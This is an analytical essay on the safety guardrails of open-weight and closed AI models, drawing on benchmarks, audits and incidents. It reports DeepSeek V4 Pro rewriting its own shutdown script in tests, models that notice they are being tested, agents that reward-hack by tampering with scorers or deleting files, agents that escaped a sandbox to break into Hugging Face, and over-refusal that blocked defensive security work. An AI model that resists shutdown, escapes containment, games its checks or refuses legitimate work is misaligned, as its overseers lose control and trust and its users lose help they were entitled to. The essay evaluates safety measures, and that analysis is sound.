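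The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as the sexual exploitation of children and help with weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, or depends heavily on context, such as privacy. This makes the scores easier to interpret, since few people would defend answering the harmful requests, but a high score does not show how a model handles harassment or medical advice. Malicious use of tools, which Arena tested, is planned for a later version.

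Nvidia and Microsoft helped write the list of risks that accompanies the index, and Reflection and Nous Research were among the companies that supported it. All four train models themselves, which is a reason to look closely at what the index leaves out. Still, leaving out contested subjects is defensible in a first version.

Artificial Analysis ran the open-weight models on its own machines without any moderation classifier, and reached the closed ones through their developers' services, with whatever filters those services use. This is its most important choice for the question of defaults. It was meant to imitate what a motivated person could do with each model. Such a person would probably not install a filter on a private copy, but could not remove the one on OpenAI's servers.

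The comparison is a fair measure of how much resistance someone would meet when trying to misuse each model in the most convenient way. It also gives a company planning to run an open-weight model without a filter a realistic idea of what its users would encounter.

The comparison can't show which developer trained its model better. If a closed model scores 90 and an open one scores 70, the whole difference might come from a classifier on the closed model's servers. The open model's score also doesn't predict how it would behave on the servers of a host that adds safeguards. To assess the model separately from the service, testers have to know which one produced each refusal. Artificial Analysis also examines this distinction.

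### One DeepSeek model with and without its filters

Testing the same model with a hosted safeguard on and off measures the safeguard's effect more directly. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an open-weight model released on 13 August 2026.

One test checked whether the model would resist being shut down. It gave the model access to the script (a short program) meant to switch it off. 范 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* that the model rewrote the script in 40% of cases without DeepSeek's guardrails and in 12% with them, so the guardrails prevented about 70% of the rewrites.

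The results for misuse were similar. When Concordia's testers tried to get round the model's refusals, adjusting their approach as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Turning the guardrails on raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the area with the smallest gain, the guardrails recovered less than half of the points lost to the attacks. The guardrails helped a great deal, but even DeepSeek's own customers did not get complete protection.

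DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the study. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and that the two agreed the fee in advance. The 40% figure is unfavourable to DeepSeek, which supports that account. Concordia has also written a risk-management framework with Z.AI, a DeepSeek competitor whose GLM 5.3 was one of the models used for comparison.

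A better reason for caution is that the model often seemed to notice it was being tested, particularly in the tests of shutdown and of whether it kept to its goals. It also sometimes looked for shortcuts in the test environment. Either habit could have pushed the 40% up or down. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, also stresses that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests and not in live use. Concordia judged that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long periods. The drop from 40% to 12% is more informative than either number alone because both versions faced the same artificial situation.

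Concordia found that, with guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. That finding is of little use to someone who downloads the weights without the guardrails. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) says the results raise questions for companies that prefer to host their models themselves. Unless these companies build their own filter, they get the version that rewrote the script in 40% of cases.

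Concordia also found DeepSeek's August model considerably safer overall than its April predecessor. Mistral's October comparison, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only about half of malicious cyber requests, did not show this improvement. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese AI-safety group had already reported in October that safety controls were stronger than in earlier versions, although the model could still disable software intended to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

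The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas Concordia tested. For example, it could help a person find and exploit weaknesses in software, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Concordia warned that a less capable model that rarely refuses can still be riskier to deploy than a more capable one with strong safeguards.

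On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy of retesting its models without external guardrails before releasing their weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

A before-and-after test like Concordia's works only if the tester changes nothing else. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one on Moonshot's servers with the company's filter on and one on a third party's servers without it. But the first version also reasoned at length before answering, while the second answered directly, so the comparison can't measure the filter's effect separately from that of the reasoning. It is still realistic, because many deployers will face this combination of changes when they move from a developer's service to another host.

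### What Gray Swan's tracker adds

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to make models misbehave, and builds benchmarks from their attacks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December, compiles the results in 78 reports on individual models. The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident.

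Two of the 17 benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. Both are closed models from large companies with their own servers, so these rates are a point of comparison for startups' default safeguards, not a measure of them.

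The latest contest, which ran from 16 to 27 November, included Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron family. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding, compared with 0.3% for the hardest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Because Nvidia is an established chipmaker, this result suggests that a permissive default does not simply reflect a lack of money or staff.

The contest also gives some idea of how much skill an attack takes. The 4,508 participants had signed up to break AI models and sent 5.7 million messages in total, but only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, got a model to break its rules even once. Some of the others may have given up after a few tries.

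*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst on agent behaviour. Closed models also vary widely. One of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures reward hacking, or cheating on an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work. It runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a closed model, cheated in 62.8% of scenarios.

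Reward hacking differs from answering a harmful request because the user has asked for nothing wrong. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Refusal training and classifiers that look for harmful requests would probably miss this. A deployer who gives an open-weight model access to real files therefore needs to limit what the agent can do, even if the model reliably refuses harmful requests.

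### Mistral's newer models

The evidence on Mistral's current defaults is thinner and comes mainly from the small, informal test in which Ministral 8B (December 2025) refused 77% of plainly harmful requests, while Mistral Small (March 2026) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (May 2026) refused between 93% and 97%. The tester ran the models without added instructions on 30 prompts, chosen from a public set of 313 to cover its different subjects. An automated grader scored the answers against published criteria, and the tester read a sample of the worst ones to confirm that they contained real harmful content.

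With only 30 prompts, each refusal percentage is very uncertain. Ministral 8B refused 23, which is consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from 59% to 89%. A model that refused 28 could have a true rate between about 79% and 98%. The two ranges overlap, so comparing just these two models would not show whether Mistral had improved.

Other results make it more likely that the models improved. The 3- and 14-billion-parameter models that Mistral released alongside Ministral 8B did about as badly, while both of the later models did well. Researchers at Microsoft had tested Ministral 8B on the same benchmark and found that it gave harmful answers to 30.5% of requests, compared with 23% in the small test. The earlier models' poor results therefore seem real. The later models refused requests at about the same rate as similar open-weight models from other companies.

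The age of a Mistral model therefore matters a good deal to a deployer. Someone still running the Ministral 8B they downloaded in December 2025 probably has a model that answers about a quarter of plainly harmful requests. The newer models' high refusal rates apply only to requests that people make openly, since the same test found that these refusals can fail under adversarial pressure.

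## What is gained by refusing less?

The best evidence that refusals can do harm comes from computer security. People who defend software have to study attack code and reproduce flaws, so their requests often look like an attacker's. Hugging Face, the public library of models, ran into this problem in July 2026 when it investigated a break-in to its own systems.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The intruder was an AI agent. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on a benchmark that measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws. The models escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the benchmark's answers. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

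Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands and the providers' guardrails blocked them. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would usually take.

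A later, longer report from Hugging Face identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. In a passage quoted by the security company PromptArmor, Hugging Face complained that the models' guardrails treated taking an exploit apart "the same as launching one". GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the agent's encrypted code, according to an extract in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

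Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, inside Hugging Face's systems. This benefit came from having the weights, so a stricter open-weight model would have provided it too. Such a model might also have avoided some of the blocking. Hugging Face's first account describes requests that providers blocked, which could mean that the models refused them, that classifiers on the providers' servers blocked them, or both. If classifiers did most of the blocking, switching to any capable model without them would have solved most of the problem.

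Hugging Face also did not need a model that would answer every request. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, refused 87% of malicious cyber requests in a comparison that Mistral published in October. If GLM-5.2 refused at a similar rate, a model with a good deal of refusal training could still do the defenders' work.

Fortune (2026) quoted David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, as saying that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not have limits on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to prepare for incidents by vetting a model they could run themselves.

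The attack itself also complicates Sacks's argument. One company's models refused too much in this incident, but the security training organisation SANS points out that OpenAI was running the attacking models with reduced cyber refusals for the test. Normal refusals might not have prevented the break-in, since nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face.

### Mistral Large 4

Three months later, Mistral used the same argument to promote Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters. On 6 October it opened a public preview through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model on Mistral's servers. According to Mistral AI, selected partners and state authorities were testing a less moderated version that also had "expanded cyber capabilities". Mistral meanwhile trained the model for three more weeks. It published the improved weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026,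 *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

Mistral's main evidence was a score of 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and patching real flaws. Mistral said Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. If so, the problem Hugging Face encountered in July still existed in October.

The test, which Mistral did not design, is part of an index of defensive security work. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it has 131 tasks, each from a different open-source project written in C or C++. The model must find a memory-safety flaw (a mistake that lets a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch), reproduce it to show that it is real, and write a patch. Artificial Analysis doesn't ask for a working exploit, and it charts "safety blocks" separately from successes.

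A near-zero score is useful to a security team choosing a tool, because a model that refuses the job is no help. But it doesn't show how well the model could do the job if its provider allowed it. When Mistral presented the 82%, it also didn't say whether the result came from the public preview or the less moderated version.

The final version did less well on the whole index, scoring 51%, behind two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, nevertheless called Mistral's model "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding" in an interview for *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), although his claim about cyber is inconsistent with Mistral's own chart.

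Willingness is also different from skill, so a security team that chose a model only because it seldom refused could end up with a poor one. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes a test in which agents try to break into 100 practice systems without seeing the source code. Mistral Large 4 solved 3, while Claude Opus 5, a closed model, came first with 22. However, the test measures attack skills, not repair, and Opus 5 is an older model than the one that refused in the other test.

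Mistral also claims that the released model refuses attackers' requests. Mistral measured the 96.6% refusal rate itself, as an average over the cyber-related prompts in JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The first two benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and AgentHarm consists of harmful tasks for agents with tools. The table shows Mistral's results for its own model and for open-weight rivals.

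| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 96.6% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview version | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

The lead over Kimi K3 is less than three points, which could be a difference of only a handful of answers if the benchmarks contain few cyber prompts. The average could also hide a weaker result on one benchmark. If all three counted equally, Mistral Large 4 could have refused everything in two of them and only about 90% in the third. The benchmarks are also public, so any developer can train a model on similar requests.

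### Can a model tell defence from attack?

The 82% and the 96.6% suggest that Mistral Large 4 usually helps defenders and refuses attackers. They don't show that it can tell the two apart when both request the same technical task. Requests in the harmful-use benchmarks tend to have an obvious purpose, while the tasks from Artificial Analysis involve repairing open-source code, so a model could do well on both just by reacting to a request's wording.

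A better test would keep the task the same and change only the signs of its purpose, much as XSTest paired safe and unsafe everyday questions. One version might ask the model to reproduce and patch a crash in the user's own code, and another to reproduce it in software running on someone else's server. If the model helped with the first and refused the second, that would be evidence of judgement.

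Even then, the model would have only the information the user had given it. A defender and an attacker both need to find a flaw and confirm that it is real. They differ in what they do next, after the model has answered. The model can use clues, such as a request for a patch, but it cannot verify them.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who is using it. In October, Mistral chose which organisations could use the less moderated version, which gave defenders what they needed without offering it to everyone. A closed provider could do the same, but Mistral could no longer choose who used the model once it had published the weights.

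The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the open release of models with strong cyber capabilities as a "persistent and irreversible" risk. It also sees a benefit in the delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. During that time, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

This argument depends on closed models helping defenders. If they refuse to reproduce a flaw or read an attack log, defenders lose part of their head start. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a serious objection to how some closed models work. Wider access for verified defenders would address it as well as open weights would, at least for organisations a provider can verify, but a small firm under attack on a Saturday night may not have time to apply.

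Mistral adds that attackers increasingly get around closed models' refusals, so the refusals mostly hinder defenders. This is plausible for skilled attackers. But in Gray Swan's contest in November, about three-quarters of the people who tried to break AI models never succeeded, so refusals stop some people.

### Nous Research and the case for user control

While a security team wants a model for a particular job, the startup Nous Research argues more generally that users, not developers, should decide what a model will discuss. It released its open-weight Hermes 4 models in August 2025 and described them as "neutrally aligned" and "unencumbered by censorship". The model card, *Hermes 4 14B*, gives the company's mission as producing models that are capable of "the full range of human expression" and that people can align to their own values. VentureBeat reports that Nous considers transparency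 and user control better than corporate gatekeeping, and notes that people could also use the models for harm.

Nous built Hermes 4 by training two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and a smaller model from Alibaba on about 5 million examples, most of which showed step-by-step reasoning.

Fiction is one area where users might benefit. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin et al., 2025) found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers or reworked their answers even when a prompt was clearly fictional. Hermes 4 more often treated such prompts as role-play and stayed in character, which a novelist or game designer would probably prefer. But the report based this on a small set of sample conversations and didn't count how often each model did it.

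Their main evidence on refusals is RefusalBench, a benchmark they built. They identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model scores higher for answering in 29 categories and for refusing in the other three, which cover harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The scores are averages over five runs.

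| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

Nous's smallest Hermes 4 model scored highest of all, at 74.3 with reasoning on. Qwen3 14B, Alibaba's own model built on the same base, scored 42.2. Because the two share a base model, most of the gap must come from each company's later training.

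A high score does not show that a model refuses only when it should. Nous picked requests that other models usually refuse, without separating justified refusals from unjustified ones. A model gains as much by helping with a real crime as by answering a harmless question that sounds like one, so a reader can't tell which happened more often when the score rises from 22 to 57. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by scoring harmful and harmless requests separately before combining them.

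The score also does not measure the quality of the answers. The judge checked only for refusals, so a confident but completely wrong answer would count in the model's favour.

The three reversed categories make the total harder to interpret. If Nous spread the prompts evenly, about 16 of the 166 are in these categories. A model that refused everything would then score about 9, and one that answered everything would score about 91. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored below 9, so either these categories contain fewer prompts or the model lost points on some of those prompts. It could have lost points for a good answer, since a sympathetic reply that directs a suicidal person to a crisis line isn't obviously a refusal.

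A model that rarely refuses may still be bad at following instructions. Hermes 4 405B scored 81.5% with reasoning on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about the form of its answer. The four rivals it was compared with each scored at least 90%. The claim of user control depends partly on the model following a user's detailed rules. The result also matters to deployers who plan to restrict Hermes 4 with a system prompt, though IFEval doesn't test safety instructions.

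"Neutral" is a misleading word for this approach. Nous rewarded refusals on three subjects, so it also decided what a model should refuse, though it chose different limits from Anthropic or OpenAI. A model that follows its user's values can also harm people who have no say in the conversation, such as the target of a fraud, who gains nothing from the user's freedom to choose.

Nous Research does deserve credit for publishing the text of the answers from its tests, so anyone who doubts the scores can read what the models wrote. It did the same for a later model in *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, where it again reported the best RefusalBench result of any popular model. Hermes 4.3 also fits on an ordinary graphics card, so people can run it privately.

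### Customers who fear losing access

Some businesses have a more practical reason to avoid closed models. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from Mistral's customers in finance, manufacturing and regulated industries such as healthcare, who worry that a provider could cut them off. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for nearly three weeks. Stock argued that nobody can cut off access this way once a model's weights are public.

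The example gives a good reason to keep a copy of the weights, but it does little to support weaker guardrails, because Anthropic's customers lost access over doubts that the guardrails were strong enough. According to Fortune, the government acted after receiving reports that someone had bypassed Fable's guardrails on cyber tasks. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances that its cyber guardrails were robust.

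A copy of the weights also guarantees access only to those who can run the model. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs about a terabyte of memory, more than 70 times as much as the smaller gpt-oss model. Many customers will have to rent it from a host, which can still suspend them or add filters. They can, however, switch to another host and keep using the same model.

Customers may also want to set their own rules. Mistral AI says open weights let organisations do advanced security work "under their own policies". A bank's fraud team has the same need, because it has to classify scam messages that a cautious model might decline to discuss. The consultancy Booz Allen, which tested Mistral Large 4, praised the freedom to adapt the model to its clients' needs and keep their data where the law requires.

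Mistral sells these benefits, so its account of what customers want is partly advertising. The benefits are real, but most don't depend on a permissive default. Inkling 2 Small complied with the fewest harmful requests in Arena's December ranking, and a company that downloads it can keep it, retrain it and run it under its own rules, just as it could with Mistral Large 4. A more permissive model has an advantage only if the stricter one refuses work the company needs and retraining it would cost too much.

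## Should deployers carry the burden of safeguards?

A developer can defend weak default guardrails by arguing that safeguards are somebody else's job, without claiming that refusals do harm. Mistral's Arthur Mensch made this case at the Sifted conference in October 2023, comparing Mistral's models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. He said the application maker, meaning the deployer, was responsible for "the safe distribution of AI systems", Sifted reported.

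A month later, Mensch used the comparison against the EU's plan to regulate AI models themselves. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He said governments ban malware but don't regulate the C programming language. He held much the same view in May 2026, when he said of Mistral's military customers that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026).

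The comparison with C is imperfect because someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how, whereas a language model can write it for them. Developers also train behaviors into a model, such as following instructions, and could train it to decline some requests too.

### The argument step by step

The argument does not depend on the comparison. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Whether an answer is harmful depends on the context.
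2. The deployer knows the context and controls the users, the inputs and the outputs.
3. Anyone who downloads a model can remove the safeguards inside its weights.
4. The developer cannot monitor a downloaded copy or recall it.
5. Therefore the deployer should supply the safeguards.

Mistral's leaders have asserted that deployers should carry the burden of safeguards more often than they have argued for it. But when the company launched its moderation service in 2024, it did write that undesirable content is "very specific to a given context". Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), defend that premise most fully in *AI safety is not a model property*, though they hold developers more responsible than Mensch does.

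Even if all four premises are true, they show only that deployers should supply some safeguards. They would excuse the developer from supplying any only if deployers do so in practice and safeguards inside the model would then add little protection. Mensch's view that model makers should supply tools doesn't show that either condition holds, since a tool protects nobody until a deployer installs it.

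### Does harm depend on context?

Narayanan and Kapoor take phishing as their main example. A phishing email may say only that a project deadline is near and that the recipient should click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, which would make it useless for marketing and many other tasks.

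Tests of Kimi K3 suggest that the same is true in computer security. The model refused 94% of malicious cyber requests in Mistral's October comparison. But in tests by the British and American government institutes, it helped develop exploits and carry out simulated attacks "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most likely explanation is that the prompts in Mistral's comparison made a harmful purpose obvious, while exploiting a known flaw in a test looks like a security team's ordinary work. The testers may also have run the model differently.

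The premise that harm depends on how a model's output is used fails for some content. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that sexual material involving children is wrong however it is used, and they call it important to train models to refuse requests for it. Pixtral's answers to Enkrypt's CSEM prompts would have been unacceptable in any product.

At first they also listed sexual images that people make of others without consent, but they withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the image agreed. They still thought it reasonable for a developer to refuse all requests for nude images, because this inconveniences legitimate users much less than refusing all requests for emails would.

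That reasoning applies well beyond images. A developer doesn't need to know the context of a request if refusing everyone does little harm. For example, a developer can refuse to explain methods of suicide by default, because hardly any product needs a chatbot that does so. The deployer's knowledge matters far more for a subject like fraud, which many products need a chatbot to write about.

Where context does matter, the deployer may lack it too. A company that sells an email-writing tool, for example, may have no more information about a customer's intentions than the model has. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Their essay therefore supports putting defences outside the model, but not necessarily on the deployer.

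*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with several of their points but rejects any blanket rule. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes skill. The examples above support this view, since a single rule would handle either child abuse material or business email badly.

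### What a deployer knows

A deployer usually knows more than the developer about who will use a model. The maker of a homework helper knows its users are children, and can require accounts, add a moderation classifier and limit what an agent is allowed to do. Avijit Ghosh, an AI policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in a sandbox. The developer of a downloaded model has no control over those settings.

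Accounts also make misuse easier to recognise. An investigator can read hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with a real attack, whereas a model has little context for each request. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of detection far easier than building safety into the model, but they acknowledged in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence of how well it worked, because companies published so little about it.

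None of this applies when someone runs a model privately, because the user is also the deployer. If deployers are responsible for safeguards, a person planning a fraud is responsible for preventing it, and a person thinking about suicide is responsible for protecting themselves.

### Does it matter that people can remove safeguards?

People can remove guardrails from open-weight models, but their ability to do so varies greatly. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups. Ordinary users don't modify weights and rely on what others have published. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, and professional teams can rework it more thoroughly. The best-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the original developer's.

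A professional team can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for ordinary users to download. But refusal training still protects people who aren't looking for an unrestricted model, such as customers using a shop's chatbot, even if the shop never thought about safeguards.

A deployer's safeguards are even easier to remove than refusal training, because anyone with a private copy of the model can leave out a safety prompt or a classifier. If ease of removal made refusal training worthless, it would make Mistral's recommended tools worthless too.

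### Do deployers do the work?

In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a scan by two security firms that offers some evidence of how people run open-weight models. The firms looked for machines running Ollama, a free program for using these models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

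SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports on a 293-day scan, run with Censys, that recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines hosting AI models in 130 countries. About 48% of the machines advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or connect to other software. Many of those that stayed online had no password or other check on who was using them. A stranger could send such a machine requests that no company would screen or log, and its owner would pay for the electricity.

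The total overstates how many machines were online at once, because most were online only briefly. More than a third appeared just once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack) reports a separate count of just over 25,000 exposed copies of Ollama, from an April 2026 search of an index of internet-connected devices. The number reachable on a given day is therefore probably in the tens of thousands.

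SentinelLABS scanned for exposed machines and did not measure whether their models gave harmful answers. Of those machines, 56% were on the kind of networks that serve homes, so many of their owners were probably hobbyists with no product or customers. A careful company would keep its model behind its own software, where the scan would not find it. The scan therefore over-represents careless operators and can't show what share of commercial deployers add guardrails.

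Thousands of people who run these models neglect a more basic precaution than moderation, but few of them seem to have set out to make their models less safe. SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines, or about one in 870, with a standard system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is higher, because the researchers could see only some prompts and did not include models that had been retrained not to refuse. But if most operators run the models as downloaded, the developer's defaults determine how those machines behave.

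Deployers also chose from a narrow range of models. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common families by every count SentinelLABS made. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion" because responsibility is spread over thousands of homes and server rooms, while a few developers decide what runs there. Better defaults in these three families would reach far more machines than advice to every owner, but only as people downloaded the new versions.

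A rule that puts the burden on deployers also requires someone to find them. SentinelLABS could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, and it warned that security teams often can't identify who is responsible for a given machine.

### What only the developer can do

Because developers can't recall a copy of a model once it is released, they have more reason to build in safeguards beforehand, just as a carmaker that could never recall a car would have more reason to test the brakes before selling it. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that the burden moves "upstream" to training before release, and outward to the companies that distribute and run the model.

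The main example of work before release is filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the full report of experiments that the UK AI Security Institute ran with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used unfiltered text for one model and, for the others, first removed documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons.

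The filter first searched every document for terms from a list and flagged those with two or more matches. A small classifier could then judge the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. The researchers tried both methods in the final stage, where the list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5%, because it judged nearly half of the flagged documents to be harmless. Running the list search and the classifier together took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

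The researchers measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder version that did not show the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

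The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps, whereas people can usually undo defences added after training within several hundred steps.

The test with harmless text may matter more to deployers. The researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. One of the leading defences added after training quickly stopped working, although nobody had attacked it. The filtering remained as effective as before. Deployers who adapt a filtered model are therefore much less likely to destroy this safeguard by accident.

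The experiments also have clear limits:

- A filtered model could still answer questions about a dangerous subject when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model's help.
- No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.
- The models were small, handled only text and were weaker than others of their size. Mistral Large 4 has about 145 times as many parameters, and the results may not carry over.
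- Ten thousand steps is not many for someone who already has the equipment. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get, since the biology texts and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering training data also does little against general tendencies such as toxicity, so refusal training and safeguards outside the model must still handle most everyday misuse. For specialist knowledge, though, the premise that anyone can remove safeguards built into the weights is at best half true. A deployer can't make up for a developer's failure to filter, because the only sure remedy is to train a new model from scratch.

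### How much harm does a model add?

Developers also reply that a model should be judged only by the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added harm "marginal risk" and measures it against closed models and older technology, such as internet search.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk of an open model. An assessor defines the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, examines existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For phishing, fraudsters already write convincing emails, and scanners catch many of them whoever wrote the text. The added risk is therefore the number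 of additional frauds that would succeed because of the open model.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there was too little research to assess the marginal risk of open models well. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on the framework for assessing it, reported that the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws automatically and substantial for sexual images made without consent. Mensch went much further when he told TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models." The framework doesn't support his claim, because the risk was substantial in one case and a lack of evidence doesn't show that open models are safe.

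The low rating for computer security reflected what open models could do in early 2024. By July 2026 they could do far more, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

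One of the long tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

An open model that only matches the abilities of an older closed model can still add risk, because people can run a private copy without the closed model's monitoring and user accounts.

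The case has also changed in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* now finds that AI models outperform experts with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Advice still can't replace materials and practice. The finding also concerns the best models, not open-weight ones specifically, though the report puts open models only four to eight months behind.

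*Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic argued in late September that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so its warning deserves some suspicion. But results for GLM-5.2 from AISI, which sells no models, make the concern harder to dismiss.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, drew the opposite lesson from the spread of capable open models. He told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep such abilities from malicious people once others had released them. This marginal-risk argument, applied to a whole country, is fairly strong against a ban on release but much weaker as a defence of permissive defaults. A child using a homework helper gets whichever model the helper's maker chose, and is no better off because a worse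 one exists elsewhere.

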